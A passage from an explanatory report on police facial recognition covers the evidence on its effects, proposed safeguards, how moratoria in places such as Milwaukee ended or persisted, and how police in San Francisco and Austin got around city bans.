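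*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, examined crime rather than clearance. It used police reports from 2017 to 2023 to compare eight Massachusetts cities that passed bans with other towns in the state, 293 places in all. Eleven of the twelve crime measures showed no statistically significant change. The exception was reported property damage, which rose by about 4.2 incidents per 100,000 people a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 9.2. With twelve measures and the thesis's loose threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about one such result.

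Taliaferro's data can't support the thesis's firm conclusion that police have no basis for believing facial recognition improves public safety. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect, and the only other city characteristic in the model is population. The thesis also reproduces records, obtained by the ACLU, of which police departments had asked the state for searches before the bans, and four of the eight cities aren't among them. If police in those cities weren't using facial recognition, a ban could hardly have changed the crime rate.

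Gao found in a thesis on Chicago that the city's use of facial recognition after 2013 was associated with less car theft, but found no link with homicide, robbery, assault or four other crimes. As with the Massachusetts result, only one of several tests showed an apparent effect, and Gao's comparison shows only correlation.

The evidence on arrests is mixed too. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, by Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, compared 1,136 cities using 2016 data and found that police use of facial recognition was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people. A single year of data can't show whether the disparity came before the technology. If this result and the 268-city study are both right, the added disparity is probably in arrests for offences other than violent crime, which would be a good reason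 to limit searches to serious offences.

Live scanning produces arrests that are easier to count. London's police scanned more than a million faces in the borough of Westminster during 34 deployments in 2025 and made 147 arrests, Biometric Update reported. That is about four arrests per deployment and at least 6,800 scans per arrest. Some of those people were probably hard to find by other means, but the total does not show how many of them the police would have caught anyway.

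### How supporters of a ban answer

When Detroit's searches fell to nine in a year, Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, welcomed the drop but told BridgeDetroit that the number "should be zero". He said the technology is still too unreliable, especially for people with darker skin. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police oversight board, said that if police had good relationships with residents, "we're all walking facial recognition", because neighbours usually know who committed a crime. Aguilar might partly agree, since he told the Senate that trust brings in tips. But he also said that a name from an anonymous caller often leads nowhere unless police can find evidence to support it.

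Supporters of a ban can also accept that facial recognition searches solve some crimes. Americans deny the police plenty of powers that would solve some crimes, such as entering homes at will. Selinger and Hartzog object to the capacity to identify anyone, and a better clearance rate wouldn't remove that objection. But it would mean that a ban leaves more crimes unsolved, and voters are entitled to know how many.

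Facial recognition has almost certainly helped police identify some serious offenders they would otherwise have missed, because in some cases a clear picture is the only lead. No one has shown how common those cases are. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* cites recent reviews that still find limited evidence of the technology's effectiveness in police work. The available studies don't show how many crimes, if any, a ban leaves unsolved.

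Who bears the burden of proof then matters a great deal. The Policing Project's *Regulating Police Use of Face Recognition Technology* holds that police use should require both public approval and proof of a public safety benefit. Few departments could meet that standard today. Better data would help, and a federal advisory panel has recommended that federal law enforcement agencies run field trials of their AI tools that control for outside factors, according to Biometric Update. Detectives could start more simply, by writing down what other leads they have before each search.

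### What good rules contain

Friedman's testimony, the National Academies report and the police chiefs' own guidance overlap a good deal. Most of their proposals address a specific way a search can go wrong.

| Safeguard | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Serious-crime limit | Police use a powerful tool on petty offences, which they already enforce unevenly |
| Warrant or suspicion threshold | An officer searches for a protester, a critic or a stranger with no crime in mind |
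| Accuracy testing | Software that does well on clear portraits fails on blurred stills, or fails more often for some groups |
| Second examiner | One analyst trusts the software too much and nobody notices |
| Lead-only rule with corroboration | Police arrest someone for looking like the culprit |
| Disclosure to the defence | A defendant can't challenge a search that he or she never hears about |
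| Audits | Improper searches sit unnoticed in the logs |
| Public reports | Residents can't tell whether the tool is worth having |

Detroit limits searches to violent crimes and home invasions. Friedman would permit them for crimes like murder, rape and child kidnapping, but not for petty offences or to find people who are in the country unlawfully. He noted that San Diego's police had used facial recognition on communities of colour at up to 2.5 times the rate expected from their share of the population. Gao recommended the opposite, that police should use it only for non-violent crimes, because the Chicago data showed no benefit for violent ones. That recommendation relies heavily on one weak correlation, and it would limit the tool to the cases where a mistaken arrest is hardest to justify.

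Police usually don't have a name when they run a search, so they can't show a judge that a particular person probably committed the crime. Friedman's version of a warrant rule would instead require them to persuade a judge that the picture shows a real suspect in an offence on the permitted list. This would stop searches made out of curiosity, but it would do little about false matches, because those happen after the judge has approved the search.

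Testing sounds simple, but a single accuracy percentage tells a police department very little, because it hides the trade-off between missing the right person and returning the wrong one. Somebody looking for a lost child would accept more wrong faces to avoid missing the right one, while a detective looking for a robber should be more careful. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency known as NIST, runs the main public tests. Friedman praised them but listed four gaps as of 2021:

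- Vendors choose which algorithm to submit, and it may not be the one they sell to police.
- One police database was 69 times as large as NIST's largest test set.
- NIST had not compared demographic groups on the kind of surveillance images police often use.
- The tests left out the human reviewer.

Virginia's later law uses NIST tests for its 98 percent accuracy standard. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* reports that Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project has since told The Washington Post that the software is almost perfect on clear pictures in the laboratory but still has not been independently tested under real police conditions. The article attributes wrongful arrests mainly to police who skip basic checks. That favours rules about police conduct, though the article also acknowledges that people are harder to regulate than algorithms.

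The second examiner is a safeguard against people's tendency to defer to a computer's answer. Guidance from the Major Cities Chiefs Association, described by Biometric Update, recommends a second examiner and would restrict access to trained specialists who are not directly involved in the investigation. Friedman would go further and "blind" reviewers, as good practice already requires for officers who show photographs to witnesses. A reviewer who knows which face the software or a colleague preferred is not giving an independent opinion. Independent review may become more important as software improves, because recent research suggests that newer algorithms return more incorrect faces that closely resemble the person being sought.

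Friedman asked federal agencies to work with defence lawyers and civil rights experts on a common standard for the further evidence that a lead-only rule requires. Detroit's 2024 settlement closed one gap by barring police from putting someone in a line-up solely because of a facial recognition lead. They must first find independent, reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.

Police should disclose more than the fact that they ran a search. Friedman wants agencies to record and disclose the probe image, its quality, the matches the system returned and the outcome of the investigation. Willie Lynch's lawyer in Jacksonville could have used that information to argue that somebody else sold the drugs. The same records would let an auditor check individual searches and let the public see the totals. Detroit's police report their searches to a civilian board but can't say how many ended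 in an arrest, so a reporting rule has to require outcomes explicitly.

Supporters of regulation disagree about some of the rules. Friedman would have police search driver's licence photographs as well as mugshots, because decades of unequal drug enforcement have filled mugshot databases with Black and Latino faces. If police may search at all, he says, "we should all be in the pool". This would spread the risk of a false match more fairly, but it would also create the permanent line-up of ordinary drivers that Selinger and Hartzog warn about. Searches of a larger database also tend to return more people who are not the suspect.

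It is also not settled who should write the standards. MeriTalk reported that the National Academies recommended that the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security set up a working group to develop them for federal, state and local police. The federal government could make following the standards a condition of the grants that help departments buy the technology. A department that paid for its own system could ignore them unless its state or city made them law.

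## Temporary moratoria and how they end

In 2019, some people who wanted police to stop using facial recognition proposed a moratorium with conditions for ending it, rather than a permanent ban. That May, the week San Francisco's supervisors first voted for their ban, two researchers told VentureBeat that the city was a good model but that they favoured a moratorium.

Mutale Nkonde, then a fellow at the Data & Society Research Institute, said a ban sounded "really appealing", but a moratorium would give researchers time to audit the software and study its failures on darker-skinned faces. The results could then support "a grounded legal argument for a ban". She also expected a moratorium to pressure companies, which would have little reason to invest in a product without a market.

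The other was Clare Garvie of Georgetown, who had changed her mind. In 2016 she and her co-authors had concluded that facial recognition could benefit people if governments regulated it. Three years later most governments had not regulated it, police were using it anyway, and she knew more about the risks. She now wanted a nationwide halt until communities had a say and "very, very strict rules" were in place. Before the halt was lifted, she wanted mandatory tests for accuracy and bias, close court supervision, minimum standards for photographs and public reports on use. She wanted live scanning and searches of driver's licence photographs banned outright.

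Nkonde saw a moratorium as a step towards a ban, while Garvie, who thought police use was inevitable, saw it as a step towards rules. Much of a moratorium's political appeal is that people who disagree about the final policy can vote for the same halt. If they don't resolve that disagreement later, the moratorium's wording determines the outcome.

In June 2020, the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, also called for an immediate suspension of government and private use of facial recognition wherever it could foreseeably harm people's rights. The committee thought the technology was not yet reliable enough to use fairly without safeguards, and wanted legal standards for accuracy, transparency and accountability in place before use resumed.

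Brian Hofer, a lawyer who helped write San Francisco's ordinance, preferred permanent bans because, like Selinger and Hartzog, he worried more about accurate software than about errors. A moratorium that required only accuracy would end just when the software became what he feared most. Garvie's longer list of conditions partly addresses this concern, but only if somebody checks that all of them are met.

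### How eight moratoria turned out

People who want a moratorium to continue have to act if it has an end date, but if it lasts until a condition is met, it is usually people who want to resume use who have to act. With a condition, it also matters who decides whether it has been met. The table covers five halts that governments or police imposed and three that companies announced.

| Who had to stop | When the halt was due to end | What happened | Who acted |
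|---|---|---|---|
| California police, with body cameras | January 1, 2023 | Lapsed | Nobody |
| Baltimore businesses and city agencies, but not police | December 31, 2022, unless the council extended it | Lapsed | Nobody |
| Vermont police | When the legislature authorizes use | Still in force at the end of 2024, with an exception | The legislature, to add the exception |
| New York State schools | July 1, 2022, or when the education commissioner gave permission, whichever came later | Made permanent for facial recognition in September 2023 | The commissioner |
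| Amazon, in sales to police | June 2021 | Extended indefinitely | Amazon |
| Microsoft, in sales to police | When Congress passes a national law | Condition still unmet | Nobody |
| IBM | No end date | Permanent from the start | IBM |
| Milwaukee police | When the department finishes a policy | Still in force in September 2026 | Nobody yet |

Virginia replaced its 2021 ban with detailed rules on use. None of these moratoria ended that way, although a main purpose of a moratorium was to buy time to write rules.

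California's prohibition began in January 2020. Its sponsor, Assembly member Phil Ting, had originally proposed a permanent ban, and the three-year limit was a compromise. In 2022 a bill to remove the end date failed in the state senate. Because the prohibition would expire on its own, opponents only had to block that bill.

Baltimore's ordinance, which took effect in September 2021, was unusual because it restricted shops and most city agencies but exempted the police, which the city did not then control. The council could extend the ordinance for five years if it held hearings and found that the prohibition still served the public. The council did not extend it, and it expired the day before California's moratorium.

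In 2020, Vermont's legislators barred police from using facial recognition until the legislature passes a law authorizing it. By the end of 2024, the only exception was for child sexual exploitation cases, which legislators had added in 2021. Legislators could also lift a ban by passing a law, so in practice this moratorium works like one.

The Lockport school district, near Buffalo, switched on a facial recognition system in January 2020. New York's legislature then passed a law, signed that December, that stopped schools from buying or using biometric identification technology while a state technology office studied it. The office reported in August 2023 that the risks of facial recognition in schools might outweigh the benefits. The education commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned facial recognition in schools the following month but let districts decide about other biometric tools, such as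 fingerprint readers.

The study was finished more than a year after the July 2022 date in the law. The prohibition lasted until that date or until the commissioner gave permission, whichever came later, so schools could not start using the technology while the study was unfinished. California's law had no such clause. New York's decision was probably also easier, since school districts have less political influence than police and the state had other ways to secure its schools.

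### Companies that stopped selling

All three company halts came in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to police until the country had a national law, Amazon stopped such sales for a year, and IBM left the business (Axios, *Bill would ban police use of face recognition*, 2020). Amazon said it hoped a year would give Congress enough time to pass rules. Congress did not pass any, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its halt until further notice.

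Amazon's and California's halts both had end dates, but only Amazon's was extended. The company could extend its halt on its own, while California's supporters needed majorities in two chambers and the governor's signature. A company can end its halt just as easily, and it can decide what the halt covers. IBM said in 2020 that it was leaving general-purpose facial recognition, but in 2023 it signed a contract to supply Britain's Home Office with a biometrics system that includes face matching.

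These halts also left police free to buy from other companies, and Clearview AI kept selling searches throughout. Microsoft's condition may have given the company a reason to support a national law, but Microsoft could not pass one itself, and police departments that wanted the software had little reason to wait for one.

### A federal moratorium, proposed four times

The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act would have imposed a nationwide halt. Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley announced it in June 2020, soon after news of Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit. It would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology immediately. Congress can't simply order state and local police to stop, so the bill would have required their governments to pass similar prohibitions before receiving money from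 the Byrne programme, a large source of federal grants for policing.

Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020) pointed out that the bill had no time limit. Federal use could resume only if Congress passed another law explicitly authorizing it. The bill's 2020 text also listed what that law must contain, including who may use the technology and for what purposes, minimum accuracy rates for different groups, audits, and due process protections. This is close to what Garvie had asked for. But Congress would judge whether its own law met the conditions, and a later Congress could drop any of them.

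The bill "never made it out of committee" in its first Congress, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Renew Effort to Ban Federal Agencies from Using Facial Recognition Tech* (2021). Its sponsors tried again in June 2021, and that version also died in committee, Gizmodo reported. In 2022 Representative Ted Lieu and other Democrats offered a narrower bill that would have let police run searches with a judge's warrant, but it did not pass either. A third version of the moratorium followed in March 2023. *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use of Facial* (2023), the sponsors' announcement from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, named eight members of Congress, none of them Republican.

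On September 25, 2026, Markey, Merkley, Jayapal, Pressley and Rashida Tlaib reintroduced the bill. Markey's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, said it would "halt" government use, while Jayapal's office had used the word "ban" in its 2021 and 2023 announcements; either word fits. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reported that federal biometric systems would still need explicit authorization from Congress, and *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reported that the grant condition also remained. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

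Federal use has grown while the bill has been pending. Mills reports that Customs and Border Protection has been extending facial recognition during 2026 to all foreign travellers at air, land and sea crossings. Congress's failure to act has kept Microsoft's halt in place, because ending it depended on a new law, but it has also let federal agencies carry on, because no moratorium applied to them.

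### Milwaukee

Milwaukee's police used facial recognition for years before the city had any rule about it. In April 2025 the department acknowledged that it had been getting results through other agencies' licences for two to three years without a written policy. The practice probably began earlier. Heather Hough, chief of staff to the police chief, later told the city's Fire and Police Commission that it went back to before Jeffrey Norman became chief in 2021, according to KFIZ's *Police in Wisconsin want to use facial recognition technology but face pushback*.

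Nobody outside the department could easily find out how often this had happened. Supervisors gave officers instructions verbally, and the department's log began only in 2024. Holmes reported that the ACLU of Wisconsin asked for records, waited five months and threatened to sue before police replied that they did not track requests in individual investigations. A search of the city's email for "facial recognition" found 196,688 messages from 2020 to 2025. The ACLU eventually learned of 18 investigations. It then examined cases that police had presented to city commissions as examples, and found that some of the police reports did not mention facial recognition.

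The department disclosed its borrowing in 2025 because it wanted a system of its own. Biometrica, a data company, had offered two free software licences in return for 2.5 million booking photographs. Eleven members of the city council wrote to Norman in May to oppose facial recognition, and the city's Equal Rights Commission voted unanimously against it. Norman did not sign the contract but let the borrowing continue.

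That came out at a meeting of the Fire and Police Commission on February 5, 2026. More than 60 residents attended, and testimony lasted about three hours. Some feared that federal immigration agents would get the data, and others talked about false matches. Late in the evening, Commissioner Krissie Fung asked whether the practice was continuing. Inspector Paul Lough answered, "As needed, right now we are using" it, according to *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026). Bree Spencer, who was chairing the meeting, had not known and said her trust was "diminished". Norman told the commissioners he was "slow walking" a formal policy to hear more opinions.

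The next day the department announced that Norman would order all its members to stop using facial recognition immediately. It would not acquire a system for now, and would not resume using the technology until it had finished a policy in consultation with the commission, the council and the mayor. The police union said it was "deeply concerned and disappointed". The county sheriff, who had signed a letter of intent with Biometrica, soon dropped her plans as well.

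A 2023 state law, Act 12, took away the commission's power to write police policy, but the commission can still issue directives to the chief, as Jannene (2026) explains in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Commissioners had openly discussed doing so at the meeting. By stopping voluntarily, the department avoided a directive and kept more control over when it could start again. Norman ordered the halt, so he or a later chief can lift it. Breaking the public promise to finish a policy first would be embarrassing, but the department made that promise voluntarily.

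Act 12 lets the council change police procedures by a two-thirds vote, but only after a procedure exists. The council therefore has nothing to amend until the department writes a facial recognition policy, and the halt is due to end when that policy is finished. Alderman Scott Spiker has urged the police to finish the draft quickly, which makes sense if he wants the council to have a say, though it also brings the end of the halt closer. The department has not said what the policy must contain, so a single page limiting the use of matches to investigative leads would meet the stated condition for ending the halt.

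The ACLU of Wisconsin welcomed the halt but said it was up to Norman "to prove" that the department would follow through. In April both the police and the sheriff said nothing had changed since February. In September, Blake (2026) reported in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice* that the halt was still in place but prosecutors were still pursuing cases in which police had used the technology earlier.

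Those cases show a limit of any halt that applies only to future searches. Prosecutors told the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service that they give the defence whatever they receive about facial recognition, and that in one 2021 case they handed over all five possible matches. But they can't disclose a search that police never told them about, and the police department did not answer questions about what it passes on. Public defenders in Wisconsin now train their lawyers to look for vague phrases such as "investigative lead" in police reports.

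### Conditions that nobody tests

None of the eight halts ended because testing showed the software was good enough. Nkonde's plan and some of Garvie's conditions depended on that kind of testing. Federal scientists at NIST were already measuring accuracy and bias, but none of the halts made their results a condition for resuming use. No government gave an independent body the job of deciding whether police were ready to use the technology.

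New York's schools came closest, because the law named an office to do the study and an official to make the decision. The law set no standard for approval, so Rosa still had to weigh risks against benefits. That may be unavoidable. An examiner can check an error rate or a minimum photograph quality, but someone with public authority has to make the political judgement of whether a community has had enough say in how police watch it.

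A vague condition for lifting a moratorium can suit either side. Opponents of the technology can keep saying it has not been met, while police who write their own policy can say it has. Anyone drafting a moratorium, including a pause in frontier AI, can avoid some of this by specifying who decides, what evidence they must consider, and whether the halt continues if the decision is late.

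## Whether bans stop police use

San Francisco's police broke the city's facial recognition ban at least five times in its first two years. Two officers sent photographs to other agencies and asked them to run the searches, so the police didn't need their own software.

The practice drew national attention in May 2024, when MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post that police in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans this way. The evidence came from public records requests and from people who shared documents on condition of anonymity, according to PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024). San Francisco's police had told the city's supervisors about their requests more than a year earlier, in a letter that few people noticed.

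### Two officers in San Francisco

In that letter, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) described four requests. In May 2020 an officer asked an analyst at a fusion centre, an office that pools information for many police forces, to search for suspects in two robberies and an assault on an elderly man. In June 2021 another officer asked a fusion centre, and then the police in neighbouring Daly City, to identify the suspect in a stabbing. None of the searches produced a match. Ten days after the last search, a San Francisco officer recognized the stabbing suspect from an ordinary police alert.

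One of the four requests covered two crimes, which probably explains why the Post counted at least five searches. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* says the police admitted to six.

The department was slow to tell its officers about the ban. The ban took effect in July 2019, but the department held its first training in September 2020 and did not issue a bulletin explaining that officers also could not use results from outside agencies until January 2021. The officer who asked for searches in May 2020 may not have known they were illegal. The officer who made two requests five months after the bulletin had much less excuse. SFist reported that a police spokesman, Evan Sernoffsky, admitted that the searches violated the ban but said nobody had authorized them.

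The letter doesn't mention a 2020 gun case that had already caused a row at City Hall. Police had sent out a bulletin asking for help identifying someone suspected of firing a gun. According to The Markup, the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, replied with a name it had found using facial recognition. The San Francisco Chronicle found, according to i360Gov's summary, that investigators may have built their case partly on that match. The police said several officers had recognized the suspect before the match arrived.

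The case may be missing from the letter because the letter lists requests for facial recognition, and the bulletin was a request only for a name. But Mike Sena, the centre's director, told The Markup that the centre runs a facial recognition search whenever it receives an identification request. An officer could therefore trigger a search without mentioning the technology or even intending to use it.

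Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told the Post that police send "be on the lookout" messages to other departments as an unspoken request for a search. Sernoffsky called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory" and denied that the department routinely did anything beyond the cases it had made public. Sena's account shows that the department's list could be complete and still leave out searches that its bulletins caused, but not whether officers intended those searches.

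### Austin's helper in the suburbs

Austin forbids city employees to use facial recognition or information obtained from it, with some exceptions. Its police nonetheless recorded 13 requests to a neighbouring department for face searches, and some led to arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*.

The help came from Leander, a suburb half an hour north that has no such restriction and has a Clearview AI account. Austin officers emailed David Wilson, a Leander officer, to ask for searches. Wilson ran several and emailed most of the results back. Clearview prohibits police customers from sharing account access, but Wilson could run searches for Austin without giving anyone there a password. The company's chief executive promised to stop police from exporting results as well.

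Austin's city council said it had not known about the complaint. The Austin case is more troubling than San Francisco's because people were arrested and repeated emails to the same helpful officer look like a habit.

### Five routes around a ban

San Francisco and Austin both prohibited the use of facial recognition results from outside sources, so their police had to break the law to get them. Police elsewhere may not have to. The Markup reviewed 17 bans in early 2021 and found six places where officials said the law still allowed police to get results from others: Pittsburgh, Boston, Madison in Wisconsin, Alameda in California, and Northampton and Easthampton in Massachusetts. The review doesn't show how often police in those cities did so.

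A city's ban may not stop its police from using another agency's facial recognition. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology that another government entity operates. Council member Ricky Burgess voted for it under protest and told his colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." In Alameda, an assistant city manager testified that the city would not buy the software but could benefit from the FBI's during a crime spree.

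Officials can also interpret a ban as allowing uses that its supporters think it forbids. Northampton's police chief, Jody Kasper, said the department could use facial recognition results from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the city's law forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including an officer's time. Until a court decides who is right, officers will presumably follow their chief's interpretation.

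Clearer drafting can prevent such arguments. Minneapolis bars its police from using the county sheriff's system or asking the sheriff to run a search for them, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. Portland, Oregon, forbids its bureaus to request facial recognition results or direct an outside body to use the technology for them.

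Police can also get facial recognition matches from a regional intelligence centre. Unlike a neighbouring department, the centre exists to share information, and no single city controls it. Sena said San Francisco's ban does not apply to his centre. "The worst thing I can do is hold onto a potential match," he told The Markup. A city can still stop its own officers from using what the centre sends, and San Francisco's police said in 2021 that they would no longer use identifications from facial recognition.

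Police can get facial recognition results from a private company or individual. Madison's police said officers could use results that businesses provided. Easthampton's police took the opposite position, accepting evidence from other police agencies but not from businesses. Several large retailers have used or tested the technology, so a shop's security staff may identify a suspect before anyone calls the police. The Marshall Project (2025) described New Orleans, San Francisco and Austin as cities whose police had found ways around local limits. In New Orleans, police worked with a private camera network.

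Portland's ban on private use restricts this source too. Lia Holland of Fight for the Future argued that businesses often have more reason than police to watch people in everyday life. The wider ban was harder to pass. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, and business groups asked for exceptions for banks, airlines, hotels and shops.

If the FBI, without being asked, sends Boston's police the name of a murder suspect found through a face search, the police may use it. The Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020) shows that a committee added the condition that no one at the city had generated or requested the evidence. Boston's loophole is therefore narrower than Pittsburgh's, since Boston's police can't request a match. The Berkeley Municipal Code has a similar exception.

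Oakland is stricter. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) requires city staff who receive an unsolicited match to destroy every copy immediately, make no use of it and report it to the city's privacy commission. It makes an exception for evidence that could clear somebody, if the law requires staff to keep or use it.

Oakland's rule removes the incentive to hint, but it also requires detectives to ignore a lead that may be correct, and it works only if they know where the lead came from. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts said police often have trouble telling whether a tip came from facial recognition. Crockford worried that police would ignore a local law covering all outside information, and thought a federal restriction would work better.

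In June 2026, NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported on a Department of Homeland Security document with plans to give local police the technology that federal immigration agents use. An officer with the app on a phone wouldn't need to ask police in the next town to run a search.

Whether a city ban covers the app depends on the ban's wording. Boston and Oakland forbid their employees to use any facial recognition system, whoever owns it. San Francisco's current ban refers to city-issued software and devices, so police might argue that it doesn't cover an app on a federal phone. Pittsburgh's exemption for other governments' technology seems to allow the app outright.

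San Francisco's own law may also let its police use facial recognition in some cases. The San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) interprets Proposition E, a 2024 ballot measure, as letting police use facial recognition on video from drones that are chasing vehicles. The measure removed those drones from the chapter that contains the ban. The same audit lists facial recognition software among the technologies of the district attorney and the sheriff, who can exempt themselves from the ordinance.

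### What happens to police who break a ban

Cities that agree on what to prohibit have chosen quite different remedies.

| Remedy | San Francisco | Oakland | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit for a court order | Yes, if the city fails to correct the violation within 30 days of notice | Yes | Yes |
| Damages | None | At least $1,000 for a person the violation affects | None |
| Legal costs for a winning plaintiff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
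| Exclusion of evidence | None | None | Yes, but only from city proceedings |
| Discipline | No provision in the ordinance | Retraining, suspension or dismissal | Retraining, suspension or dismissal |

San Francisco's 30-day period makes sense for violations a department can fix, such as a missing policy or an unauthorized camera. It is less clear how a department could correct a search that finished months ago. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019) requires the city to post a notice describing what it did about a violation, but does not define a correction. A department might delete the results, retrain the officer and argue that this corrected the violation and left no grounds for a lawsuit.

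Oakland's law gives people the strongest reason to sue, but they first have to learn that police searched for their face. They are especially unlikely to learn of unsuccessful searches, and all five known San Francisco searches were unsuccessful. Boston's exclusion rule keeps the results of unlawful searches out of hearings before city bodies, but it doesn't apply to criminal trials, which take place in state courts that the city doesn't control.

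The best-known penalty in Portland's facial recognition ban applies to private businesses, such as a shop that scans its customers, but not to the police. JD Supra's *Portland's New Facial Recognition Ban Increases Litigation Risk, Creates Uncertainty* describes this penalty, damages of $1,000 a day, as giving the law "teeth".

No one is publicly known to have been penalized for breaking a city's ban on police facial recognition. San Francisco's police department faced no consequences, according to SFist, and Sernoffsky would not say whether it had disciplined the two officers. Its internal affairs division investigated the 2020 requests, and the Department of Police Accountability, a separate city agency, investigated those from 2021. The police department did not include either inquiry's conclusions in its letter to the supervisors. Officers may have been disciplined privately, but that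 would do little to deter others.

Private lawsuits have not yet ensured that police comply. Secure Justice, a nonprofit run by Brian Hofer, sued San Francisco in 2024. Hofer said the police had "ignored every single right-to-cure letter". According to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), the suit alleges that the department sent face searches to Daly City and the regional intelligence centre, and failed to produce dozens of required policies for other technology. Secure Justice believes the illegal searches were more widespread than the police have admitted. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. San Francisco* describes an earlier suit under the same ordinance, which concerned police watching protesters through live cameras rather than facial recognition.

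Matt Dorsey, a San Francisco supervisor and former police spokesman, calls such suits "baseless but costly" and wants to discourage them. His bill, still pending when Bultman wrote in 2026, would put large financial obstacles in the way of anyone suing under the ordinance. EFF argues that private suits are essential because officials who are supposed to oversee other officials rarely have the resources to do it.

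The city's auditors found a similar weakness. No city body monitors whether departments comply with several parts of the ordinance, and departments report complaints against themselves. If a department doesn't disclose a violation, the supervisors and the public may never learn of it. The audit was also unlikely to catch an illegal face search, because the auditors checked samples of technologies that already had approved policies. The large bill that Bultman described would have the city audit compliance every five years instead of every year.

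The San Francisco Police Department lists a facial recognition report among its surveillance reports for 2022, but none for 2023 or 2024. The department may have had nothing to report, or it may have left searches unreported. An auditor could ask the agencies that run the searches. Emails between Austin and Leander revealed Austin's requests, and the regional centre and Daly City may have similar records of San Francisco's requests.

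### How much searching a ban prevents

The five known searches in San Francisco come to about 1.6 a year for every million residents, a rate that can be compared with the rate in a city that permits facial recognition. The city's letter covers July 2019 to February 2023, about 3.6 years, and the 2020 census counted about 870,000 residents.

New York's police ran more than 22,000 searches between 2016 and 2019, according to Ban the Scan's *Your face is not a serial number*. The table treats that period as four full years, so its yearly average is too low if the count began partway through 2016. The table also includes Minneapolis, whose police used the county's system 237 times in the five years before the city's ban.

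| City and period | Recorded searches | Years | Residents (millions) | Searches a year per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, under its ban | 5 | 3.6 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| New York, with use permitted | 22,000 | 4 | 8.8 | 625 |
| Minneapolis, before its ban | 237 | 5 | 0.43 | 110 |

New York's rate is almost 400 times San Francisco's, but San Francisco's ban did not cause all of that difference. Police in San Francisco and Oakland were not using facial recognition in May 2019, when CityLab (2019) reported on the proposed bans, and San Francisco had already stopped testing it. New York also has an unusually large police department with its own system, and its figures come from earlier years than San Francisco's.

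The San Francisco figure also leaves out unrecorded searches. The city would have needed about 540 searches a year to match New York's rate, which would be hard to conceal, but only about 95 to match Minneapolis's. It would have passed 95 if its police sent the regional centre two bulletins a week with a suspect's face and the centre searched every one, even if no officer asked for facial recognition. No one has published the number of bulletins, so the true rate could be many times 1.6 and still be far below New York's.

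Austin's rate is harder to calculate, but it was at most about 14 recorded requests per million residents a year, even if all 13 came in one year. Detroit, which permits searches under strict rules, had about the same rate in 2025, when its police ran nine. A ban that doesn't stop every search and a strict set of rules may therefore produce similar rates of recorded searches, though one year in Detroit is too little to establish a pattern.

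### Ending use, reducing it or hiding it

Bans have not ended police use of facial recognition. San Francisco police admit breaking their city's ban, and Austin police made arrests after searches that the city's ban prohibited. Bans in some other cities still let police use facial recognition results from outside sources.

Bans probably do reduce use, mainly by preventing police from making facial recognition routine. An officer can ask a friend in another department to run a search, but a software contract, a trained unit or a network of live cameras is much harder to hide. In Boston, police told the council in 2020 that they didn't use facial recognition because it was unreliable. They also wanted to upgrade their video analysis software, which could recognize faces unless someone turned that function off. The ban requires them to leave it off even if they come to trust the technology.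 In cities like Boston and San Francisco, where police were barely using facial recognition, a ban mostly helps by preventing later searches.

Searches that continue under a ban are harder to see, which supports part of Osoba and Yeung's argument that bans drive use out of view. But police also hide searches in places where the technology is legal. Miami police identified protesters with facial recognition but mentioned only "investigative means" in the arrest reports, and defence lawyers learned about the searches from NBC reporters. Lifting a ban would remove one reason for secrecy, but it would not give defendants a right to know that police had used facial recognition.

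Minneapolis could provide a better test than San Francisco, because its police were using facial recognition regularly before the city banned it. Hennepin County recorded those 237 searches. If the county has kept equally good records since February 2021, they should show whether requests from the city's police stopped, but not whether officers turned to another agency.

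## Whether use rules restrain police

Where police may use facial recognition, the most common restriction is the lead-only rule, which requires evidence besides the match before an arrest. Many departments have this rule in writing, but their detectives have often ignored it.

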